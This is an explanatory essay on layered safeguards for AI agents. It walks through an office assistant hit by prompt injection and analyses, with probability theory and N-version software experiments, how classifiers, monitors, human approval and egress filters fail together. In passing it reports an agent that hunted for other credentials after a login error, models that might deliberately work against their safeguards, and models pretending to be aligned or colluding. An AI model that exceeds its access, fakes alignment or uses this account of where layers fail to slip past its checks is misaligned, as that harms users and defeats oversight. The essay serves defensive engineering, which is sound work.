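# Defense in Depth for AI Agents When No Single Layer Is Reliable

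## AI agents, their failures and the layers that guard them

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. It can send a message, edit a file or place an order itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans toward a goal over several steps.

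Agents take actions, so their errors have effects outside the conversation. Developers therefore surround the model with safeguards, or *layers*, that can prevent, block, limit or report a harmful action. The *stack* is all the layers around one agent. Every known layer sometimes fails, so developers use several and hope that one will catch what another lets through, a strategy engineers call defense in depth. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI developers are adopting this strategy to limit the impact of any single safeguard's failure.

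### An office assistant

Suppose an AI office assistant can read its user's email, open web pages and send messages. The user asks it to read this week's emails from a supplier, check the price page they link to, and send Mike a summary. The application adds this request to the developer's standing instructions and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox. Ordinary code runs the search and appends the emails to the prompt. The model processes the longer prompt and produces a second call, to open the price page. The cycle repeats until the summary is sent.

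*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something. Only the sending tool changes anything here. But opening a web page can also leak private data, because the data can be written into the page's address and whoever runs the site then receives it.

The prompt is the weak point of the design. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's emails all reach the model as one stream of text. According to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), current models do not rigorously separate these parts. Every turn of the cycle adds more text and another chance of error. If the assistant also keeps notes between sessions, a bad instruction it stores today can affect an unrelated task next month.

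### Three sources of harm

An outsider can attack the assistant by prompt injection, which means planting text in material the assistant reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. The outsider doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the assistant will find it, such as sending an email. Microsoft (2025) says prompt injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

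An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a request to "email Mike about the project update" when the address book holds more than one Mike, and the agent sends confidential material to the wrong one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report on the company's coding agent, distinguishes such honest mistakes from overreach, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Anthropic also lists a model that pursues a goal of its own. This too is a failure of the agent itself, but such a model might deliberately work against the layers rather than just get past them by accident.

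Finally, the user may intend harm and, for instance, ask the assistant to write and send fraudulent messages to colleagues. In *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, Ho distinguishes direct attacks, or jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its rules, from indirect attacks by outsiders.

A layer can work well against one source of harm and do nothing about another. A detector of planted instructions would not catch the mistake in the case of the two Mikes, because no instructions were planted. A check that each action matches the user's wishes may stop an injection, but it will approve the fraudulent messages because the user wanted them. A cap on how many people the assistant may write to in an hour works the same way whoever is at fault, but it does not stop a single misdirected email.

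### From a planted line to a sent email

An outsider sends the user an email with one line instructing the assistant to find a draft contract and forward it to an outside address. The user then asks for a summary of the inbox. The contract leaks only if the email enters the prompt, the model follows the instruction, the application runs the search and the sending call, and the message leaves the company. Developers can place a layer of defense at each of these points.

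Some are *learned layers*, whose verdict comes from a trained model. Others are *fixed-rule layers*, where ordinary code applies a stated rule.

| Layer | What it examines | What it does | Learned or fixed-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Incoming text, before the model processes it | Detects; prevents if the application then blocks | Learned |
| Safety training | The whole prompt | Prevents | Learned |
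| Privilege separation | Which component asks for which action | Prevents some actions, limits others | Fixed-rule |
| Output classifier | The proposed action or reply | Prevents | Usually learned |
| Human approval | A description of the proposed action | Prevents | Neither: a person decides |
| Egress filter | Where outgoing data is going | Limits | Usually fixed-rule |
| Monitor | The sequence of actions over time | Detects | Usually learned |
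| Logging and recovery | Completed actions | Detects afterwards, limits lasting damage | Fixed-rule |

An input classifier checks the planted line first. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and lets the application decide whether to block the text or respond another way. Anthropic's equivalent lets the text through with a warning attached. Detection is hard because legitimate email is also full of instructions. "Please send me the contract by Friday" may be a coworker's ordinary request, and Kim and colleagues trace many *false alarms* (harmless actions or requests that a layer blocks) to this blurred boundary between data and commands. They also report that attackers who adapt to model-based detectors often get past them.

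If the text gets through, the next obstacle is the model's own training. Developers train the model on many examples of attacks to teach it to ignore the planted instructions. Similar training teaches it to refuse a user's harmful requests. Díaz and colleagues accept that new kinds of attack can still fool such a model, and that its failures are hard to predict.

Privilege separation assumes that the model may obey injected instructions. The developer splits the agent into components with different powers, so that the one that processes email cannot send any, and the one that chooses tool calls never receives the email's raw text. A permission check in code can add further limits. In one of Google's examples, a rule blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Such rules are also quick to change. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating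 indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes configuration updates as the fast response to a new attack, followed by retraining of the learned layers. However, an assistant split into separate components does some jobs badly or not at all.

An output classifier judges the action itself. Anthropic's version receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool results because planted text would appear there. In the office example, the classifier would receive the request to summarize the inbox and a call that sends a contract to a stranger. It can judge that the call doesn't match the request without seeing the email that prompted the call.

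Human approval weakens with use because people stop checking what they approve. It ought to be the strongest layer, since the user knows whether anyone asked for an action such as sending a contract. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. To test how people respond to dangerous ones, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the classifier, and people may take more care with their own files than with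 a test environment. Even so, the decline in refusals makes human approval a poor last resort. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends that code trigger the review, because a model under an attacker's influence may skip it.

An egress filter limits where an agent can send data, whatever the reason for sending it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes one that removes suspicious links from the email summaries its assistant writes. Microsoft blocks an attack in which the assistant's reply includes an image address containing private data, so that displaying the reply sends the data out.

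Monitors that check a whole sequence of actions may catch harm that checks on single actions miss. Reading a contract and sending an email may each be authorized, but as Chu points out, the combination can be harmful. However, monitors don't reliably distinguish unusual but harmless behavior from the start of an attack, and if a monitor only raises an alert, the email may go out before anyone responds.

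Once an agent has done damage, the remaining task is to find out what happened and undo it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs and rollback hooks among an agent's control points. These help a great deal when the agent has deleted a file and a backup exists, but they cannot undo the disclosure of a contract that a stranger has already read.

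### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defense in depth is older than AI agents. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in the glossary entry *defense-in-depth* as a security strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across several layers of an organization. The best-known picture of the idea comes from accident research. In *Human error*, written for doctors, the psychologist Reason (2000) compared the defenses of a hospital or a power plant to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

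Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a user who clicks "approve" without reading. Latent conditions are older decisions that lie dormant until something triggers them, such as an administrator's decision to give the assistant access to every shared folder. That decision widens the holes in several slices at once.

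The Swiss cheese model became very popular, but people interpret it differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them in healthcare quality work. Only 16.5% recognized that a procedure that reduces the consequences of an error also counts as a slice. Logging and recovery are slices of this kind. When asked how to make a system safer, 89.4% chose plugging a hole and 31.8% chose adding a slice. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces the model's development over about ten years and reviews its critics.

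For AI agents, the Swiss cheese picture leaves out how often the holes line up. Perneger describes them as opening and closing at random, but Reason himself wrote, in the same article, that mishaps are far from random and that similar circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. If the same odd email causes errors in the input classifier, the model and the output classifier, three layers may protect little better than one. Anthropic's study with the testers gives a small sign of this problem. The testers stopped 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones that the classifier let through, or about 5%. The picture also leaves out attackers, who can send a hundred different emails instead of waiting for the holes to line up by chance.

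Layers sometimes depend on each other, so a developer can't always add one without affecting another. Kim and colleagues describe a filter that, while cleaning incoming text, removes safety instructions that a later layer relies on.

### What a veto costs

In most stacks, any layer can block an action, so an action goes through only if every layer allows it. Adding a layer therefore reduces the number of harmful actions missed or leaves it unchanged, provided the new layer does not weaken the others. It can also block more harmless actions. If ten layers each block 1% of harmless actions, the stack blocks between 1% of them, if all ten layers block the same actions, and 10%, if no two layers block the same action.

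Anthropic's output classifier makes the opposite trade, accepting more missed harms in exchange for fewer false alarms. It blocks an action only if both of its two stages flag it. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's staff, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But it also raised the *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that a layer lets through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The first set is small, but the miss rate rose in both.

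People switch off layers that annoy them with interruptions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some time turned off permission prompts or set the program to stop prompting about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A stack with too many false alarms can therefore end up with fewer working layers than a smaller one. Anthropic also tries to limit the disruption from each false alarm. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

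### A failure rate and a guarantee

A layer's failure rate, whether for misses or false alarms, measures how often it failed on a particular set of cases. A *guarantee* is a property that holds for every input as long as its stated assumptions are true. Microsoft makes the same distinction between probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design.

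A very low attack success rate does not guarantee that an agent is safe. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is a good result, but it covers only those 72 scenarios, which the testers had optimized against a different model. It does not show what an attacker could achieve by working on Opus 5 directly.

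Now suppose the mail server accepts the office assistant's messages only if the recipient is inside the company. Planted text cannot get around this rule by persuading the model, because the model has no part in the decision. The rule keeps the assistant's mail inside the company if all of it passes through that server, the list of company addresses is correct and nobody inside automatically forwards it out. But it does not stop the assistant from emailing the wrong Mike if he works there too, or from leaking data in a web address. It also prevents the assistant from sending the user's reply to the supplier. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where they are available, but notes that nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injection deterministically.

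A stack of layers can be judged on two criteria. The first is whether its *joint miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is far below the miss rate of its best single layer and stays there when an attacker adapts. The second is whether the stack guarantees anything, and if so, against which harms and under what assumptions. Ten classifiers might do very well on the first criterion and still guarantee nothing, because a harmful email that passes all ten may exist even if no test has found it.

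## What probability theory says about combining layers

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the appeal of defense in depth with a stack of ten layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases. If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another, all ten will miss the same case once in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). A single layer ten times as reliable as any of them would miss one case in a hundred. Dung and Mai then suppose that all ten layers fail on exactly the same cases. The stack then misses 10% of harmful cases, just as one layer would, so the other nine are useless.

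A developer who tested each layer separately could not tell these two stacks apart, because every layer misses 10% in both. The stacks differ in how much their layers' misses overlap. Engineers developed much of the theory of overlap in the 1980s for software in safety-critical systems such as flight control.

### Multiplying miss rates

The product rule multiplies the layers' separate miss rates to get a joint miss rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies it to an imaginary insurance assistant with made-up miss rates. When a user openly asks for something forbidden, the model complies 40% of the time, the input classifier misses 30% of such requests and the output filter misses 50%, so the joint miss rate is 6%.

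The same layers do much worse against an instruction planted in a document that the assistant retrieves. The input classifier never receives the document, so adding the classifier to the model lowers the miss rate only from 80% to 76%. The output filter lowers it to 42%, and it falls to 4.2% only when the developer adds privilege separation. A layer that cannot detect a kind of attack has a 100% miss rate for it, so adding that layer does not lower the combined miss rate. The product rule therefore needs separate miss rates for each kind of attack, and a stack's average can hide a kind that only one layer can stop.

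Darapaneni and colleagues also describe cases where the rule is wrong. Text that deceives the agent's model may also deceive a judge model from the same family. Two classifiers that cannot parse transliterated Telugu will miss the same messages. In such cases, the second layer misses far more of what reaches it than its overall miss rate suggests.

### Measuring the overlap of two layers

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with a correlation coefficient, φ (phi). It is 0 when two layers miss cases independently, positive when they miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

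joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule and the second is the correction for overlap.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models judging agents' actions. With a similar φ of 0.4 and two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases, the first term is 0.01. The square root is 0.09, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.09, or 0.036. Together the layers miss 4.6% of harmful cases, nearly five times the 1% that the product rule gives.

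The second layer is still worth having because it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a positive φ shrinks the benefit of a second layer but does not remove it, as long as that layer blocks something the first lets through. However, the second layer misses 46% of the cases that get past the first, while a developer who knew only its overall miss rate would expect it to miss 10% of them.

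A correlation that hardly matters between two poor layers can account for nearly all the joint misses of two good ones. If two layers each miss 1% and φ is 0.1, they miss about 0.11% together, eleven times what the product rule predicts. If each misses 0.1%, the same φ makes the joint miss rate about a hundred times the prediction.

The value of φ can also mislead when the layers differ in quality. Two layers can reach φ = 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Otherwise, with p₁ as the lower rate, Yang gives the ceiling as

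highest possible φ = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

If one layer misses 1% and another misses 50%, φ can be at most about 0.1. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing to the stack. If two layers each miss 10%, a φ of 0.1 means that their misses overlap only slightly.

The formula assumes that both layers check the same input in parallel. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that layers in a real stack often run in sequence, and that an early layer may change the text a later one receives.

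With more than two layers, the φ values for each pair don't determine how often all the layers miss the same case. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of cases and φ is 0 for every pair. All three may miss the same case anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time, because φ does not measure whether the third layer misses the cases that the first two both miss. Knowing why layers miss the same cases helps predict how a whole stack behaves.

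### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that failures can overlap even when the builders work entirely separately, so layers need not share training data or a development team to fail together. Their NASA report analyzes a technique in which several teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Supporters of the technique hoped that separate work would lead to independent failures.

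Eckhardt and Lee's model starts from the difficulty of each input, which is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Applied to safeguards, the difficulty θ (theta) of a harmful case is the probability that a layer misses it. Suppose two layers have nothing in common except that the same cases are hard for both. On a case of difficulty θ, both miss with probability θ × θ, so on any one case their misses are independent. The joint miss rate over all cases is the average of θ², and a standard identity splits it in two:

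average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, so it is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise. Some cases are almost always harder than others, so layers of this kind miss the same cases more often than the product rule predicts.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy, such as crude planted instructions, and a layer misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they look like ordinary requests from a coworker, and a layer misses 91% of them. Each layer then misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%, or 10% overall. Two layers together miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3%, so the second layer barely helps. Ten such layers would still miss 3.9%, whereas the product rule gives one case in ten billion.

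This happens because a miss is evidence that the case is hard. Before any layer gives a verdict, the chance that the case is hard is 10%. After the first layer misses it, that chance rises to 91%, and a hard case will probably get past the second layer too.

Dependence between failures matters even for layers that rarely fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example in which every version of a program handles 99% of inputs correctly. A randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two versions fail together on 0.37%, about a hundred times the 0.0034% that the product rule gives. Eckhardt and Lee show the same effect in a system that takes a majority vote among versions that each fail on two in 10,000 inputs. Five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it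 takes seventeen with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs.

Under majority voting, adding versions can also make the system worse if more than half of them fail on some inputs. A stack in which any layer can block an action avoids this problem, because one layer can stop a harmful action even if the others miss it.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, applies the model to checks rather than programs. It considers procedures for finding software faults when some faults are harder to find than others. Repeating the same procedure finds fewer faults than it would if the runs were independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The same reasoning applies when an agent's developer runs one classifier twice, hoping the second run will catch what the first missed.

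The model is better for explaining overlap than for predicting it, because nobody can list every harmful case with its difficulty. Its results are also averages over all the versions that teams might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions rather than assume there is none. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found strong dependence among separately written programs in an experiment.

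### Layers with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for every version. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If teams have to use different methods, an input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B. The formula for the joint miss rate becomes

joint miss rate = (average of θA × average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

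where θA and θB are the difficulties of a case for the two layers. The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both and negative if one layer tends to be strong where the other is weak. A variance can't be negative but a covariance can, so two layers can do better than independent ones.

For example, divide the harmful cases into two halves. Layer A misses 19% of the first half and 1% of the second, and layer B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. In each half, one layer misses 19% and the other 1%, so both layers miss the same case 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of the 1% that the product rule gives. Two layers that each had A's miss rates would both miss 1.8% of cases.

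Littlewood and colleagues write in their 2001 review that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, and that the result might turn out to be a mathematical curiosity. They are more confident in the weaker claim that if two methods are equally reliable on average, using both is at least as good as using one of them twice, even when the covariance is positive. Littlewood and Miller extend this to larger systems in which one success is enough. For example, when building five versions with three equally good methods, it is better to use two methods twice and the third once than to use one method three times and the others once each.

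The condition "equally reliable" matters because a very different second layer may be so poor that a second copy of the first would do better. But two mediocre layers with different weaknesses may also beat the two best layers on the market. A developer therefore can't tell which pair to choose by ranking layers by their separate miss rates.

It is also hard to know whether two methods are really different. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that AI-written programs still failed together when the researchers varied the model, the programming language and the harness, which is the software that runs the agent. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, these changes did not produce fundamentally different methods. Classifiers bought from two companies may not be fundamentally different either. The argument is stronger for pairing a classifier that judges an email's wording with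 a rule that checks the recipient's address, because the two use different information.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Layers can also fail together, even on easy cases, because of a fault in the system around them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define common-cause failures as events in which a shared cause produces multiple failures, and warn that these events can defeat the purpose of redundancy. In an agent's stack, two classifiers may run on the same cloud service. If the application allows an action whenever no verdict arrives, a single outage disables both. A user who turns off all the checks at once has the same effect.

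Reliability engineers often describe this risk with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If a layer misses a fraction p of cases, common causes account for βp and separate failures for the rest. For n layers of this kind,

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p and β both at 10%, two layers together miss about 1.8%: 1% from common causes and 0.8% from separate failures that coincide. Three layers miss about 1.07%, and ten miss 1%, because adding layers reduces only the coinciding failures. Lowering the remaining 1% requires removing the common causes, for instance by having the application block actions when a classifier doesn't respond.

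This model is crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every layer or none, although an outage might disable three of five. The value of β also has to come from past failures or expert judgment. Past failures are a poor guide if someone can trigger the common cause deliberately, and the same is true for every other rate in these calculations.

### Probability and deliberate attacks

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability applies to attacks because it describes what the defender can predict, not how a failure happens. Many security specialists doubt that it applies at all, because an attacker doesn't pick emails at random and an attack that exploits a fixed flaw may work every time. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this objection confuses the two.

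Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks for the same reason it applies to software failures. Nobody knows which input a program will receive next or where its undiscovered bugs are, so the time of its next failure is uncertain. Some engineers once disputed this, calling software failures "systematic" because a program with a bug fails whenever it receives a certain input under the same conditions. Similarly, the defender doesn't know what an attacker will try or when it will succeed, even though the attacker acts on purpose. The attacker is also uncertain, having incomplete knowledge of the system. For one-off events like these, Littlewood and Strigini treat a probability as a degree of belief, which does not require a long series of identical trials.

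Littlewood and Strigini accept that deliberate attacks differ from accidents in some ways. Attackers who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the time to the first successful intrusion is a separate question from the rate of later ones. Estimates may be feasible for vandalism by large crowds but close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. Littlewood and Strigini want designers to compare alternatives consistently and state their assumptions so that others can challenge them, but they do not promise accurate forecasts. They also ask what "sufficiently secure" could mean without some notion of probability.

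This is a good reason to use probability, but it doesn't justify reusing a joint miss rate measured on ordinary cases. Every rate in the formulas is an average over some mix of cases, and an attacker can change the mix. In the earlier stack, 10% of cases are hard. If an attacker learns to send only those, each layer misses 91%, two layers together miss 83% and ten miss 39%. Because the remaining cases are all equally hard, the first two layers now fail independently and φ falls to zero. A low φ is therefore reassuring only if the layers also have low miss rates on the cases an attacker would choose.

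Littlewood and Strigini also discuss the common complaint that anyone who can defeat one safeguard can defeat two copies of it. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. Having 13 servers protects well against fires and floods, which rarely strike several sites at once. It also helps against an attacker who must break into 13 buildings or guess 13 good passwords. But if all the servers have the same software flaw, attacking 13 takes little more effort than attacking one. And if an attacker can corrupt the whole group by taking over any one server, the extra servers only provide more ways in. Whether copies help depends on the attack, so a designer has to assess each threat separately.

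### Making layers fail differently

Littlewood and Strigini use the term *separation* for isolating layers from influences that might make them fail together. A developer could run two classifiers on different cloud services, or keep text that might contain planted instructions away from one of them, as Anthropic does with its output classifier. Separation can at best make the layers fail independently, and it will usually fall short of that because the layers still face the same cases, some of which are harder than others.

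*Forced diversity* means deliberately building the layers in different ways, so that unavoidable influences affect each layer differently. The designer might combine a classifier with a permission check, or train two classifiers by different methods. The layers' failures can then be negatively correlated, as in Littlewood and Miller's model, but the designer is still hoping that the differences will help.

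*Tailored diversity* requires knowing where each layer is weak, so that the designer can make each one especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For example, if tests show that an output classifier often misses private data in web addresses, the designer can add an egress filter aimed at links. Littlewood and Strigini found no tailored diversity in the security designs they reviewed, which mostly relied on separation or forced diversity.

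Tailoring requires miss rates for each type of threat. Littlewood and Strigini work out the mathematics for pairs of intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for signs of a break-in, and it applies equally well to an agent's layers. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Type of harmful case | Share of cases | Layer A misses | Layer B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 50% | 5% | 60% |
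| The agent's own mistakes | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| All cases | 100% | 42.5% | 35% |

Both layers look poor in the bottom row, and the product rule applied to those rates predicts that 14.9% of cases get past both. If the layers instead miss cases independently within each type, the separate rates imply that 3% of planted instructions and 8% of mistakes get past both layers, or only 5.5% overall.

Even if that assumption is wrong, the pair cannot miss more of any type than its better layer does. The joint miss rate is at most 5% for planted instructions and 10% for mistakes, so it is at most 7.5% overall. Calculating this limit doesn't require φ. If the mix of types changes, the pair still misses at most 10% overall. But if an attacker finds planted instructions that are much harder to detect than those in the test, the 5% limit no longer holds. Finer categories help with this, but testers can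 only measure miss rates for categories they have thought of.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment techniques, which are methods of training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. They compare seven techniques and consider whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, including any loss of performance.
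- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the technique.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behavior in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
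- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favors the highly rated ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| Learning from AI feedback | A model rates outputs against written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
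| Weak-to-strong generalization | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | Capability, deception, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
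| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger one on the result | Cost, generalization; deception and collusion disputed |

The last entry is marked "disputed" because Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary table but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

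The three techniques at the top of the table require few extra resources and fit easily into current training practice. They are also the most alike, since five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared training process and to their reliance on work being easier to evaluate than to do. A developer who combines all three may therefore get much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Debate and representation engineering share only one of these conditions, bad generalization, which could make every technique except Scientist AI fail. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest.

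The comparison is a conceptual analysis, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory, and contains no measured correlations. An entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Calculating a joint miss rate would also require knowing how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it occurs. Two techniques that share five conditions might still fail on different occasions, and so fail together less often than two that share only one, if that one is common.

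It also has limited relevance to an agent's stack. Most of the seven techniques shape the model itself, so a developer who used several of them would mainly be strengthening one layer, safety training. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from an imperfectly aligned model. They consider these controls promising additions because the controls work so differently from the techniques in the table.

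## Experiments on shared errors without an attacker

Dung and Mai could only reason about which techniques might fail together, but researchers can measure the overlap between existing safeguards by giving them all the same cases and counting how often they fail on the same case. The best-known early measurement used ordinary software written by people.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the mid-1980s, Airbus and the Swedish railways were running pairs of separately written programs, in the belief that two teams would rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that belief in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it with each other. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks them against 15 geometric conditions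 and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Similar teaching at one university did not explain the overlap, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities.

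Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. One version failed on 231 inputs for this reason and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. However, a shared mistake does not always make versions fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong only in borderline cases. This mistake made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

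The experiment refuted independence for this one program, but the extra versions still helped a lot, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that single versions failed at an average rate of 0.0007, while a majority vote of three failed at 0.00004, a seventeenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed at a rate of about 0.000001, an improvement of several hundredfold.

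Supporters of the technique, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had worked casually and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA group, which included one of their critics, had since tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one UCLA recommended and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

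Bishop (1995) argues in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the missile program may be something of a worst case, because it combines many conditions with a logical OR. An error in one condition stays hidden unless all the others are false, so inputs that expose one version's errors will tend to expose another's, even if the errors are unrelated. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. But NASA's task left little room for masking, and its versions still failed together. In the NASA experiment, a vote of three versions failed about a quarter as often as a single version, compared with about a thirteenth as often in a later flight-control experiment with better programs.

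Bishop also describes measured cases of the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. In a study of programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, researchers switched on individual faults and tested them in pairs. Some pairs failed together far less often than chance would predict. A fault in one program always produced a wrong 1 and the corresponding fault in the other always produced a wrong 0, so one of the two programs was always right. These were single faults in early drafts of the programs, and other pairs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

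Experience with diverse software in service is also encouraging. According to CSR's *Diversity*, an overview from a London research centre for software reliability, Airbus flight-control computers and several railway systems with diverse software ran for many years without a reported safety-relevant failure caused by a software design fault. Nobody knows how well a single version would have performed in the same systems.

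### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports a rerun of the missile experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a version that passed the entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a vote among three versions failed on 131, so voting reduced failures only threefold. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

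The researchers traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Safeguards could have the same problem. Two judge models given the same vaguely worded policy may misread it in the same way, even if different companies trained them.

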